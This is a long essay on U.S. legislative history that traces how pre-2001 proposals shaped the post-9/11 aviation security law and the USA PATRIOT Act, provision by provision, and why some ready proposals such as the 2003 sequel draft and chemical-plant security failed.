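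Senator Howard Cannon tried again in January 1973 with a bill to create an Air Transportation Security Force. Its federal officers would have supported the airlines' screeners rather than replaced them, searching a person or bag only after a metal detector had gone off, and only with consent. The airlines supported the bill. Transportation Secretary John Volpe told the Senate that a new federal police force would be unnecessarily costly and wasteful, and that local officers should deal with crime at airports. Congress left the screening with the airlines.

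The airlines then came to prefer that arrangement, mainly because it let them control boarding and customer service. The Nation's *Boodle & Airline Security* blames airport vulnerability partly on their years of lobbying against a federal takeover. That lobbying probably mattered, but official inquiries also declined to propose a takeover. The 1990 commission recommended a federal security manager at each of the busiest airports, who would approve the airport's security plan and could redirect airline staff, but it left screening to the airlines. The Gore Commission wanted more federal money and leadership but did not propose transferring screening to the government.

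The working group set up on the day of the TWA crash considered and rejected a transfer. Its members thought it would shift legal liability, disrupt the airline's handling of a suspicious passenger between check-in and gate, and make hiring less flexible. They also thought searches by government employees might raise problems under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Above all, they argued that a change of employer would not by itself correct poor training or equipment.

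A few people leaned toward taking security away from the airlines. Hollings told a Senate hearing on 1 August 1996 that he was "considering whether the FAA should provide the screeners". John McCain said at the same hearing that airlines should not be responsible for security, but he seems to have had airports in mind as the alternative. Congress then ordered the FAA, in section 301 of the 1996 law, to study whether airlines should hand their security duties to the airports or the federal government, and to propose legislation if necessary. The study was the best chance to draft a plan for a federal screening workforce.

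The FAA delivered its study in January 1999, two years late. It wrote that "few have recommended" giving airport screening to the federal government, found a consensus for leaving things as they were, and proposed no legislation. It also roughly estimated that a federal workforce would cost $684 million a year, based on 15,000 screeners, 3,000 supervisors, and 429 managers and other staff, with benefits worth 35% of salary. In the autumn of 2001, its estimate was 28,000 employees and roughly $1.8 billion. The two figures may not cover the same duties, since some of the 2001 proposals also included airport patrols. Even so, the estimate more than doubled once Congress took an interest, which suggests that nobody had worked out the details before then.

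The proposal for a federal screening workforce would have done poorly on the readiness test on 10 September 2001, because it had no current bill, no favourable committee vote and no agency prepared to run it. It also fit the attacks less closely than it appeared to. FAA rules at the time allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so a well-paid federal screener who followed the rules might have let such knives through.

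The proposal did have a well-placed sponsor in Hollings, who had become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2001, after a Republican senator left his party and the Democrats took control of the Senate. This change in the politics stream, three months before the attacks, put one of the few senators who had publicly considered the idea in charge of drafting.

### Familiar issues and finished proposals

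Scholars of the act emphasise how much of it was old. Cobb and Primo (2003), in *The Plane Truth*, examined the airline crashes of the 1990s, TWA 800 in particular detail, and how Congress, regulators and the press responded. They found that crashes draw heavy coverage and prompt proposals for new rules, but that meaningful change often does not follow. The response to 11 September was therefore unusual. Cobb and Primo call many of the changes in aviation security unprecedented in their scope and speed, but add that "none of the issues was new to the political agenda" (quoted in Warnement).

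According to Warnement, Birkland argues that the Pan Am 103 and TWA 800 disasters had led to thorough debate of ideas for airport screening, so many were already "on the shelf" when the 9/11 attacks came. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises his 2006 book, *Lessons of Disaster*, as a model of policy learning based on experience from earlier events.

The history of the act's main elements supports this fairly well, with cockpit doors as a partial exception. Cobb and Primo's sentence is true even of federal screening, since people had argued about the government's role since 1970, but that does not make a federal screening workforce a ready-made proposal. The claim that federalised screening was long prepared is true only of federal standards for private contractors, which the FAA had nearly finished. Most official studies had rejected a federal workforce.

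The earlier disasters may also have helped the idea of a federal workforce because they led to a decade of audits that repeatedly found contractors missing weapons. In June 2000 GAO again judged screeners' performance unsatisfactory. The more prepared option therefore had a record of failure, while a federal workforce had not been tried. The Congressional Research Service reports that members of both chambers were frustrated by the audit findings and by the FAA's long delays, and that this past failure, combined with the scale of the attacks, led to a consensus for deeper federal involvement.

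### The Senate and House bills

Hollings's bill passed the Senate 100 to 0 on 11 October, thirty days after the attacks. It made passenger and baggage screeners federal employees under the attorney general. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association had made a similar suggestion in 1996, when he asked the Gore Commission to consider moving some of the FAA's security responsibilities to the Department of Justice.

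The vote was unanimous, but the Bush administration and some House Republican leaders objected to hiring more than 18,000 federal workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aviation Security Bill Clears U.S. Senate*. A White House spokesman warned of problems with the transition.

Don Young, a Republican representative from Alaska, sponsored the House alternative. His bill created a Transportation Security Administration inside the Department of Transportation and let its head decide who would do the screening. Most of the bill's supporters wanted contractors working under uniformed federal supervisors, with stricter training and background checks. This was close to the approach both commissions and the FAA had developed over the previous decade.

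Each side had a reasonable case. Supporters of a federal workforce argued that private companies had performed badly for years, and that supervising the same companies more closely would not persuade anyone to fly. They also wanted the public to see federal officers at the checkpoints. Supporters of contractors answered that hiring 28,000 people would be slow and expensive and might produce a bureaucracy no better than the system it replaced. They also thought managers needed to be able to dismiss bad screeners quickly, which civil service law would make difficult.

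Neither side had good evidence that its system would catch more weapons. The FAA had only recently learned to measure screeners' performance reliably, and the United States had no federal screening workforce for comparison.

On 1 November the House rejected the Senate's approach by 218 votes to 214. It then passed Young's bill by 286 to 139, as Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 421* (2001) records. The attacks had made it almost impossible for Congress to do nothing about airport security, but the policy window was open for both plans. A shift of three votes on the first ballot would have changed the House's position on who should employ the screeners.

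A committee of both chambers spent the next two weeks on a compromise, while some members complained that Congress was reacting too slowly, as PBS (2001) reported. Thanksgiving added a deadline. Hollings and the Senate Republican leader, Trent Lott, helped broker the deal, according to Government Executive's *Congress passes bill federalizing airport security* (2001), and Hollings promoted it as "an airline stimulus bill" as well as a security measure. The negotiators settled the screener question on Thursday 15 November, and their staff drafted the text overnight, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Congress OKs sweeping air security bill*. On Friday the Senate approved it by voice vote and the House by 410 to 9. James Oberstar, who had served on the 1990 commission and was now the senior Democrat on the House Transportation Committee, called it the most important aviation security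 bill in thirty years.

The law gave the Senate its federal workforce, to be in place within a year, and the House its new agency within the Department of Transportation. Because the House bill's supporters worried that federal screeners would be hard to dismiss, the law made them unusual federal employees who could be fired at will and could not strike. Passengers would help pay for this through a fee of $2.50 per boarding, up to $5 for a one-way trip. Hollings had wanted a fee to pay for baggage machines in 1996, but the FAA's 1998 study had found no consensus on who should pay for aviation security.

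Congress also allowed the head of the new agency to issue security rules immediately, without public comment or a cost-benefit analysis, subject to review by an oversight board. The FAA had just spent four and a half years on the rule for screening companies, which may explain why members agreed to such a broad power.

The compromise allowed some private screening. Up to five airports could keep contractors in a pilot programme, and from November 2004, three years after enactment, any airport could ask to leave the federal system. Congress had chosen a federal workforce for the time being and put off part of the argument until then.

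## Investigative powers: where the parts of the PATRIOT Act came from

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks and more than three weeks before the aviation security law. Some of the act consisted of extreme proposals that Congress had repeatedly rejected. Many observers saw the whole act this way, a law professor recalled in a letter published as History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005). But one of the most disputed powers had already passed the Senate, several others gave intelligence investigators tools the police already had, and one important change seems never to have appeared in an earlier bill.

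### Six weeks in Congress

The Senate first acted on 13 September, when Senators Orrin Hatch, Dianne Feinstein and Jon Kyl attached an amendment called the Combating Terrorism Act to a spending bill. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005), a legislative history based on floor debates and press accounts, reports that senators got the text about thirty minutes before the debate, which lasted about as long. Patrick Leahy, the Democratic chairman of the Judiciary Committee, objected that no committee had held a hearing on the amendment, but the Senate passed it.

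Much of the amendment only called for studies, such as reviews of the National Guard's readiness and of controls on dangerous pathogens. Three sections would have widened surveillance, and versions of all three ended up in the PATRIOT Act. Kyl told the Senate that the amendment carried out recommendations of a national commission on terrorism, and that "some" of these had already passed the Senate in an earlier bill. Wong writes that nearly half of the amendment's provisions had already passed, which is more than Kyl claimed.

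The Justice Department was meanwhile writing a larger bill. On the afternoon of the attacks, Bush had told Attorney General John Ashcroft to make sure it could not happen again. Ashcroft gave the job to Viet Dinh, the head of the department's Office of Legal Policy. Dinh asked prosecutors and agents around the country for ideas that were operationally necessary and constitutional and would have little effect on civil liberties. The department compiled about fifty proposals, most of them versions of earlier ones. One of Dinh's helpers had worked on the anti-terrorism measures that followed the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. By 13 September Dinh was promising a complete package for the next day, which his team could not have produced from scratch.

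Ashcroft handled Congress badly. Sensenbrenner, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee who later sponsored the REAL ID Act, learned of the package from television on 16 September. The White House's deputy chief of staff did not learn of it until late, and other departments never got the usual chance to comment. Ashcroft gave Congress the draft on 19 September and wanted it passed within days. Sensenbrenner would not proceed until Ashcroft removed a clause suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention before a judge.

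Opponents had organised by then. More than 150 organisations, including gun owners' and civil rights groups, endorsed a statement asking Congress to consider new laws calmly. On 21 September Bob Barr, a conservative Republican from Georgia, and four other members of Sensenbrenner's committee sent him a letter, drafted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), listing ten provisions they said needed more public debate. Sensenbrenner had hoped to get the bill through the House by 27 September, but he postponed the committee's work into October.

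Each chamber then produced its own bill. The PATRIOT Act was introduced in the House on 2 October, and the House Judiciary Committee approved it by 36 votes to 0. In the Senate, Leahy negotiated with Hatch, the White House and the Justice Department, and by 30 September he believed he had a deal on several important points. The Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT ACT OF 2001* (2001) records him telling the Senate that the administration went back on it within two days. On 4 October he and the leaders of both parties introduced the USA Act, which the Senate passed a week later by 96 votes to 1. On 12 October House leaders dropped the committee's bill and passed a text close to the Senate's by 337 votes to 79.

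Leahy wanted a conference, in which members of both chambers meet to reconcile their bills, but House leaders did not request one. Beryl Howell, who worked for Leahy at the time, published an insider's account called "Seven Weeks" in 2004. According to Wong, Howell believed that the administration avoided a conference because it feared that the members who would lead it might endanger the bill. She also described an agreement between the Senate leaders of both parties to allow only three floor amendments, all by Russ Feingold, a Democrat from Wisconsin. The Senate defeated all three.

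Negotiators settled the remaining differences informally while the anthrax letters disrupted work at the Capitol. When the House debated the result on the evening of 23 October, Democrats complained that their side had only two copies of the bill. The House passed it the next day by 357 votes to 66. The Senate passed it on 25 October by 98 to 1 (Voteview, *Key Vote 107th Congress > Senate > Vote 313*, 2001), with Feingold casting the only vote against.

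Howell tells the story from Leahy's side, which may have influenced her low opinion of Ashcroft's tactics. Wong goes further and calls the act entirely the administration's creation, but he contradicts this by writing that Ashcroft did not invent many of the measures and that some came from Congress. The histories of the individual provisions support this second account.

### Roving wiretaps and the 1996 terrorism law

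American law has two sets of rules for electronic surveillance. To get a criminal wiretap, investigators must show a judge probable cause that it will produce evidence of certain serious crimes. For foreign intelligence, they must show a secret court, set up under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. Both sets of rules can apply to a suspected international terrorist.

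Before 2001, a FISA order named the telephone company or landlord who had to help the FBI. If the suspect bought a new phone from a different company, agents had to get another order from the court. Agents can present a roving order to whichever company the suspect uses next. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, police had been able to get roving wiretaps in criminal cases since 1986.

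Wong lists roving wiretaps among the proposals that the Justice Department took from the debates over the 1996 terrorism law. The idea did come up in those debates, but the provision was different. The Clinton administration's 1995 request concerned criminal cases, where agents had to show that a suspect was changing phones to escape surveillance. The administration wanted an easier test, which Congress refused at the time but accepted in 1998, in a law on intelligence spending. In 2001 the Justice Department asked to extend roving orders to FISA, whenever a suspect's actions "may have the effect of thwarting" the identification of the company in advance. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress passed this request, now section 206, unchanged.

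A power that the police already use on drug dealers is hard to argue against, but copying it from criminal law into FISA removes one of the checks that made it acceptable. People whose calls the police intercept under a criminal order must be told once the order expires, whereas most targets of FISA surveillance never find out.

In the 1995 debate, the Senate also rejected an amendment by Senator Joseph Lieberman to allow emergency wiretaps, which begin before a judge approves them, in terrorism cases. The amendment also defined domestic terrorism to include violent or illegal acts apparently meant to intimidate the civilian population. Senators voted largely along party lines to table it, which killed it without a direct vote on the proposal itself. Ashcroft, then a Republican senator, voted to table. Leahy reminded the Senate of this in October 2001 and said that the new bill contained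 a very similar definition, according to the Congressional Record.

In 1995, many Republicans distrusted federal law enforcement after the deadly sieges at Ruby Ridge and Waco, and few wanted to give Clinton's Justice Department more power. By 2001, the president was a Republican and Ashcroft ran the department. The attacks were surely the main reason Republicans changed their minds, but the change of president had already reduced some of their resistance.

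### Pen registers on the Internet

A pen register records the numbers someone dials, and a trap-and-trace device records the numbers of incoming calls. Neither captures what people say, so the legal standard is low. A prosecutor certifies that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation, and the judge must then issue the order. Congress wrote these rules in 1986 with telephone lines in mind. An order was also valid only in the issuing court's district, which was inconvenient for tracing email that might pass through several districts.

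At least three proposals in 2000 would have updated the rules. Kyl and Senator Charles Schumer introduced a bill to make orders valid nationwide. In July the Clinton administration proposed to cover the Internet explicitly, and offered in return to let judges examine the facts behind a prosecutor's certification. The timing was poor, because the public had just learned of Carnivore, an FBI system that picked out a suspect's messages from the traffic at an Internet provider. The House Judiciary Committee approved a rival bill with stricter standards, which the Justice Department opposed. None of the three became law.

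The Senate amendment of 13 September 2001 revived the proposal. It would have let agents collect "dialing, routing, addressing" information from any electronic communication, under orders valid nationwide. Section 216 of the PATRIOT Act uses nearly the same words. The section excludes the contents of communications but does not define where an Internet address ends and contents begin. A telephone number reveals little about what is said on a call, while a web address may include the words someone typed into a search engine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, raised this problem within a week of the amendment, as Wong describes.

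Judges were still required to issue the order once a prosecutor had certified relevance. Congress therefore enacted the expansion the Clinton administration had wanted, but without the additional judicial check that the administration had offered in 2000. In an ordinary year, the proposal needed that concession to get a hearing, but after the attacks it no longer did. When advocates draft a compromise before a crisis, Congress may later enact only one side of it.

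Section 214 made a similar change to the intelligence version of these orders. Agents no longer had to show that the line they wanted to monitor was connected to a terrorist, a spy or a foreign agent. The Justice Department justified this by noting that the standard in criminal cases was easier to meet. The Senate added a rule that an investigation of an American could not be based solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech or worship.

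### Delayed-notice searches

Police officers who search a house under a warrant normally tell the owner at the time. A delayed-notice warrant, often called a "sneak and peek" warrant, lets them search secretly and tell the owner later, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Federal appeals courts had approved some such searches before 2001, but no statute set a general rule. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, required notice within seven days unless the government showed a strong need for more time.

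Drug agents sometimes want to search a suspected methamphetamine laboratory without warning the people who run it. The Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 1999 included a short clause that let officers delay notice of a search if immediate notice might have an "adverse result", a test taken from the law on stored email. The clause covered every federal crime, not only drug offences. The Senate passed the bill in November 1999 with little debate. By the time the bill reached the House, civil liberties groups had noticed the clause, and members of both parties objected to secret searches. The methamphetamine provisions that became law in October 2000 did not include the clause.

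Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act uses the same test. A judge may allow the delay if there is reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice may, for instance, endanger someone's life or seriously jeopardise an investigation. The second of these grounds is broad. Leahy told the Senate that he had obtained two limits. Officers may not take property during the search unless they show a reasonable need to, and they must give notice within a "reasonable period" instead of the 90 days in the original request. He expected judges to treat seven days as the normal maximum, but the act did not say so.

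Of all the provisions in the act, this one most closely matches an earlier shelved text. It also shows that a legislative record can mislead. The Senate had passed the clause, so it would have scored well on the legislative-record part of the readiness test, but few senators had thought about it, and it failed as soon as people read it.

### A significant purpose

FISA originally required officials to certify that gathering foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance. Courts took this to mean the primary purpose, so that prosecutors could not use FISA to get around the stricter rules for criminal investigations. In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures that limited contact between prosecutors and intelligence investigators, and the FBI often applied them more strictly than written. Government officials called the resulting barrier "the wall".

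The Justice Department's draft of 19 September would have changed "the purpose" to "a purpose" in FISA. Barr's letter listed this among its ten objections, because almost any investigation of a foreigner could have some intelligence purpose. Negotiators settled on "a significant purpose", the wording in section 218. Feingold still objected that agents could use FISA when their main aim was criminal prosecution. Officials had argued about the wall for years, but no earlier bill appears to have proposed changing these words.

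The newest of the provisions discussed here was also the most relevant to the attacks. In late August 2001 an FBI analyst, believing the wall prohibited it, refused to let a criminal investigator join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who was already in the United States and two weeks later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the analyst had misunderstood the rules. In 2002 the appeals court for FISA cases held that the original statute had never required a primary purpose test. If both were right, the problem was more how officials read the law than the law itself. Changing the wording could still help, because officials had treated the old wording as an obstacle.

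### Business records

Since 1998 the FBI had been able to ask the FISA court for records from hotels, vehicle rental companies and storage facilities. The FBI needed specific facts suggesting that the customer was a foreign power or its agent. The administration told Congress in 2001 that the FBI had used this power fewer than five times, because the effort of going to court usually outweighed the value of the records.

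The Justice Department's draft would have let the attorney general demand any relevant records by administrative subpoena, which drug investigators could already use without a judge's approval. The House Judiciary Committee kept the requirement for a court order but accepted most of the wider scope, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 215 covers any "tangible thing" held by anybody, and agents only have to state that they want it for an investigation of terrorism or espionage.

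The enacted text of section 215 borrowed from both the old law and the Justice Department's draft but matched neither. At first, librarians were the most worried about it, because the records it covered could include what people read. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the government had relied on section 215 to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls in bulk. This use had never come up in the public debate of 2001.

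### Money laundering

Most of the money-laundering title came from Congress's own earlier proposals. In 2000 Jim Leach, the Republican chairman of the House Banking Committee, sponsored a bill that the Clinton Treasury wanted. It would have let the Treasury restrict American banks' dealings with any foreign country or bank it considered a major money-laundering risk. The committee approved the bill by 31 votes to 1, but House leaders never brought it to a vote of the full House. Phil Gramm, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, also opposed it, and many banks disliked the cost of new checks on their customers.

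Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, had his staff investigate correspondent accounts, which one bank holds at another. They found that criminals could reach the American financial system through accounts that American banks had opened for poorly supervised foreign banks. In August 2001 he introduced a bill that, among other things, would have barred accounts for shell banks, which have no physical office anywhere.

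The change of Senate control that made Hollings chairman of the Commerce Committee in June 2001 also made Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat who supported action on money laundering, chairman of the Banking Committee in place of Gramm. Sarbanes's committee held a hearing on 26 September and approved a package on 4 October, which the Senate included in the USA Act. House leaders left the package out of the version the House passed on 12 October, but accepted it in the final negotiations. Leahy's speech and the narrative in Wong's history both indicate that the Senate bill included money-laundering provisions, although a summary table in Wong's history shows none.

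The final act contains Leach's special measures against foreign banks and Levin's ban on shell banks, both fairly close to the original bills. These provisions had little to do with how the hijackers got their money. The plotters sent them fairly modest sums by ordinary means, and the hijackers opened accounts in their own names at American banks. Levin and Leach had been concerned mainly with the proceeds of drugs and corruption. But both could reasonably say that terrorists might use the same channels, and that was enough to get the measures passed in October 2001.

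### Sorting the provisions

The table sorts the main provisions by where they came from. "Refused" includes proposals that died without a vote.

| Provision | Origin | Earlier history | How closely the act follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of domestic terrorism | Refused before | The Senate tabled an amendment containing one in 1995 | Very similar |
| Pen registers on the Internet | Refused before | Proposals stalled in 2000 | Same expansion, without the judicial check offered in 2000 |
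| Special measures against foreign banks | Refused before | A House committee approved them in 2000, but they got no floor vote | Similar |
| Sharing criminal wiretaps with intelligence agencies | Refused before | The Justice Department itself had objected to comparable language | Limited to foreign intelligence information |
| Delayed-notice searches | Passed by one chamber before | The Senate passed a clause in 1999, and the House removed it | Same test, with limits on seizure and a vaguer deadline |
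| Roving intelligence wiretaps | Copied from criminal law | Criminal investigators had them from 1986 | The 2001 request passed unchanged |
| Intelligence pen registers | Copied from criminal law | FISA had a stricter version from 1998 | Close to the criminal standard, with a First Amendment limit |
| Business records | Copied in part from criminal law | A narrow FISA power from 1998 and a subpoena used in drug cases | Wide scope, but the court stays involved |
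| "Significant purpose" | New | An internal dispute, apparently with no earlier bill | The request said "a purpose" |

Only one of the four provisions in the refused group had lost a floor vote, so calling the act a collection of repeatedly rejected proposals is an exaggeration. It is an understandable one, because a bill that leaders refuse to schedule fails just as surely as one that is voted down.

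The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department had once opposed language similar to the wiretap-sharing provision, partly because it thought existing law already allowed sharing in the most serious cases. The Senate amendment of 13 September called only for a report on such sharing. Six days later, the department's draft would have allowed criminal investigators to share wiretap information with any federal employee. Congress limited who could receive the information and what kind could be shared.

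Nobody had to spend years making roving wiretaps familiar before the PATRIOT Act copied them, because police, judges and legislators had worked with them since 1986. A rule that already works in a related field comes with text, a legislative record and people who know how to use it. It may be the easiest kind of ready-made proposal to prepare, as long as somebody checks whether the safeguards were copied too.

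### Powers that did not fit the failure

The most serious criticism of the act is that the Justice Department started by asking investigators what they wanted instead of asking what had gone wrong before the attacks. Wong calls this the biggest concern about the original bill and notes that most of its measures could apply equally to ordinary domestic crime. The argument is roughly that the country gave up some privacy for a benefit nobody had shown. Members of Congress accepted the new powers to prevent another attack, but the powers applied to everyone, and many had no clear connection to the failures that let the 9/11 attacks succeed.

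Leahy made part of this argument while supporting the bill. He told the Senate that no law could guarantee safety, and that this one would change procedures for all types of criminal and intelligence investigations.

The critics' strongest figures concern delayed-notice warrants. The Justice Department told Congress that investigators had used section 213 47 times by April 2003. After Congress required the federal courts to report on these warrants, the courts counted 763 requests in the 2008 fiscal year, of which three concerned terrorism and about 65% concerned drugs. In 2013 they counted 11,129, including requests to extend earlier delays. Of these, 9,401 were for drug cases and 51, or under 0.5%, were for terrorism cases. Better reporting may explain part of the growth, but it can hardly explain why most of the requests were for drug cases.

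At a Senate hearing in 2009, Feingold asked David Kris, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, about the 2008 figures. Kris answered that section 213 was a tool for criminal cases, so its use against drug dealers did not surprise him. This is a good answer on the statistics, because intelligence investigators can search secretly under FISA and the courts' figures exclude those searches. The 51 cases are therefore a poor guide to how often agents secretly search the homes of suspected terrorists. The department had also argued in 2004 that courts had approved delayed notice long before the attacks, and that Congress had merely set one national standard for it.

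But Kris in effect concedes the critics' main point. If delayed notice was always a general criminal tool, the attacks were a poor reason to enact it. Section 213 did what the 1999 methamphetamine bill was meant to do, mainly in the same kind of case.

Other powers have a more mixed record. The Justice Department said that nationwide warrants for email had helped in the case of the "shoe bomber", who tried to blow up an airliner in December 2001. It also reported using the new authority for terrorism wiretaps four times, in two investigations. One concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who tried to buy hand grenades to bomb abortion clinics. Critics replied that older powers would probably have covered that case, since explosives offences were already among the crimes for which a judge could approve a wiretap. The Congressional Research Service found no reported use of the emergency disclosure power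 for its original purpose, protecting critical infrastructure, although the power had helped rescue a kidnapped girl.

The PATRIOT Act left out the change most obviously suggested by a known failure. In August 2001, FBI agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who later pleaded guilty to conspiring with al-Qaeda. They wanted to search his laptop under FISA, but officials at headquarters thought they could not connect him to a foreign power, as the law required. The PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the attacks, included a clause from a drug bill but kept this requirement. Three years later, in the intelligence law of December 2004, Congress added a "lone wolf" provision covering foreign terrorists with no known link to a group. Headquarters may have misread the existing law in Moussaoui's case, so the change might not have been necessary.

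### What negotiators could still change

Congress altered the bill despite the speed of the process. Sixteen provisions of the surveillance title later came up for renewal. Congress had passed five of them with little or no change from the administration's request and had altered seven. The administration had not requested three others, including one proposed by Representative Barney Frank that lets people sue the government if officials deliberately leak surveillance information about them. The remaining provision protects companies from lawsuits for helping with wiretaps.

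The Congressional Research Service traces another two sections, which allow wiretaps in terrorism and computer crime cases, to the Senate bill of 4 October. But the Senate amendment of 13 September, three weeks earlier, already had similar sections.

Negotiators also removed two of the draft's harshest requests. One would have let prosecutors use evidence that a foreign government had collected from Americans in ways the Fourth Amendment forbids. The other would have let the government freeze assets before trial even if they were not the proceeds of crime. The draft would also have allowed the attorney general to detain foreigners suspected of terrorism indefinitely. The final act required him to begin deportation proceedings or bring criminal charges within seven days, and to review any longer detention every six months. Feingold thought this still allowed people to be held without trial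 for far too long.

Most of these changes concerned who had to approve a power, what agents had to record afterwards and how long the power would last. Nobody could remove an entire category such as Internet surveillance, but members who had their own proposals ready could add them. Leahy got more staff for the northern border, help for victims and money for state and local police. Much of this was in the proposals he had given Ashcroft on 19 September in exchange for the administration's draft. Even Ashcroft had less freedom to make concessions than it seemed. According to Feingold, Ashcroft told him by telephone that he might be right about computer monitoring and secret searches, but the White House then overruled Ashcroft.

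The most useful bargaining tool was the sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. The House Judiciary Committee's bill had a two-year sunset for many of the surveillance powers. House leaders lengthened it to five years, the Senate bill had none, and the administration tried to remove the sunset in the final talks. The negotiators agreed on four years, to 31 December 2005. Members who disliked a power could vote for it as a temporary measure, and the administration got the power immediately.

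The bargain over the sunset concerned which powers would expire as well as when. The version the House passed already exempted delayed-notice searches and the sharing of grand jury information. In the final talks, the negotiators exempted two more provisions, including pen registers on the Internet, according to the Congressional Record. The sunset clause also let agents keep using an expired power in any intelligence investigation that had begun before the deadline. Frank's right to sue, which was meant to restrain the expiring powers, was put on the same timetable.

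A sunset helps opponents because the old law returns if Congress does nothing. Supporters then have to find the votes after the shock has worn off. In 2005 the sunsets forced a debate that also covered provisions with no expiry date. The Senate's renewal bill would have required notice of a secret search within seven days (Congressional Record, 2005), though the ACLU pointed out that judges could have allowed longer. The House resisted, and the final law set a limit of 30 days, with extensions. It also required the annual court reports that produced the figures on drug cases.

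Congress extended the original deadline twice, to February and then March 2006, before making fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent. The other two, on roving intelligence wiretaps and business records, were given a new expiry date of 31 December 2009, according to a paper from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group. Congress kept extending that date. In 2015 another deadline, together with a court ruling against the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, helped opponents end the programme. Both provisions lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on terms for renewal, but the provision allowing delayed-notice searches is still law.

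## Did preparation cause passage? Failed proposals and rival explanations

Much of the text of the aviation security law and the PATRIOT Act was older than the attacks. It does not follow that the earlier work made a difference, since Congress might have passed similar laws in any case and had its staff write them from scratch in October. The claim that preparation mattered needs an argument, which runs roughly like this:

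1. The attacks made it nearly certain that Congress would pass some law on aviation security and some law on terrorism investigations.
2. Congress had only weeks to do it.
3. People who have to draft a complicated law in weeks use text that already exists.
4. So the proposals that were ready before the attacks decided what the laws contained.

The conclusion concerns the content of the laws. If some law was certain to pass, preparation did not cause its passage. Advocates usually have a stronger claim in mind, that their own provision became law only because it was ready. But some ready proposals failed after the attacks, so readiness was not sufficient, and some major provisions passed without an earlier draft, so it was not necessary either. These exceptions suggest when preparation matters.

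### The sequel to the PATRIOT Act

On 7 February 2003 the Center for Public Integrity (2003), a non-profit investigative newsroom, published a leaked bill called the Domestic Security Enhancement Act. Attorney General Ashcroft's staff had written the draft, dated 9 January. It would have created a DNA database of suspected terrorists and made it harder for people charged with terrorism offences to get bail. It would also have ended many court orders that limited police spying on political groups. An American who supported a designated terrorist organisation could have lost his citizenship, because the government could have inferred from his conduct that he meant to give it up.

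The Justice Department had told Senate staff that same week that it was not planning such a bill. A PBS programme obtained a cover sheet suggesting that the department had sent the draft to the Speaker of the House and the vice president on 10 January, but a spokeswoman denied this. David Cole, a law professor who reviewed the draft for the Center, suspected that officials were waiting for a good moment to introduce it, perhaps the start of a war. The United States invaded Iraq six weeks later, and the department still did not introduce it.

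In July the Los Angeles Times quoted a person familiar with the department's plans who called the proposal "dead" (*Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience*, 2003). The House had just voted 309 to 118 to deny money for delayed-notice searches, one of the powers in the original act, although that cut never became law. A joint congressional inquiry had described the intelligence agencies as inept at following the clues they already had, and some members of Congress saw little reason to give them more power. Viet Dinh, the main author of the 2001 bill, had left the department in May.

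The sequel had a complete text and an agency able to carry it out. It had no legislative record and no sponsor in Congress, and the House Judiciary Committee's spokesman said the department had not shared its thoughts. Its failure therefore shows only that a finished text is not enough. The comparison with 2001 is still useful because the same department offered the same sort of package then and got most of what it wanted, but the politics stream was much less favourable by 2003.

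Part of the leaked draft survived. Laura Murphy, the ACLU's chief lobbyist, predicted that the department would slip its proposals into other bills, and the intelligence law of December 2004 included a presumption against bail in terrorism cases much like the one in the draft.

### Chemical plants

Chemical-plant security is harder to reconcile with the idea that readiness is sufficient for passage. Senator Jon Corzine, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the *Chemical Security Act of 2001* on 31 October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks, according to the U.S. Congress record. The bill was therefore not ready on 11 September, but it was available for most of the legislative response.

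Corzine's bill would have required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to identify the plants and substances that would do the most harm in a chemical release. Owners of the most dangerous plants would then have had to reduce the hazard, for instance by storing less of a chemical or switching to a safer one. Companies already had to report their worst possible accident to the EPA, so it had information to start from. Jim Jeffords, one of the bill's cosponsors, chaired the committee that would consider it. His departure from the Republican Party had given the Democrats control of the Senate.

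The committee approved a modified version in 2002. The Center for Effective Government reports in *Chemical Plant Security Act Approved in Senate Committee* that the new text removed a clause making a plant liable for a release if investigators found a problem there. It also cites press reports from that August that Bush administration officials were pushing for very similar measures. On 15 November, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works formally recommended that the bill pass in its report, *Chemical Security Act of 2002* (2002). ProPublica's *Chemical Security Act of 2002* lists that report as the last major action on the bill.

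The Homeland Security Act became law ten days later. The act did not deal with chemical plants directly, as the Congressional Research Service (2003) notes. It required the new department to study the weak points of critical infrastructure and exempted from public disclosure the information companies volunteered about them.

The interests of the companies involved probably explain the chemical security bill's failure better than its poor fit with the attacks does. Airlines needed frightened passengers to come back, which gave them a reason to accept expensive rules. The chemical industry had not lost its customers, and it lobbied against the bill. The hijackers had not attacked a chemical plant, but they had not put bombs in suitcases either, and Congress still ordered airports to screen every checked bag.

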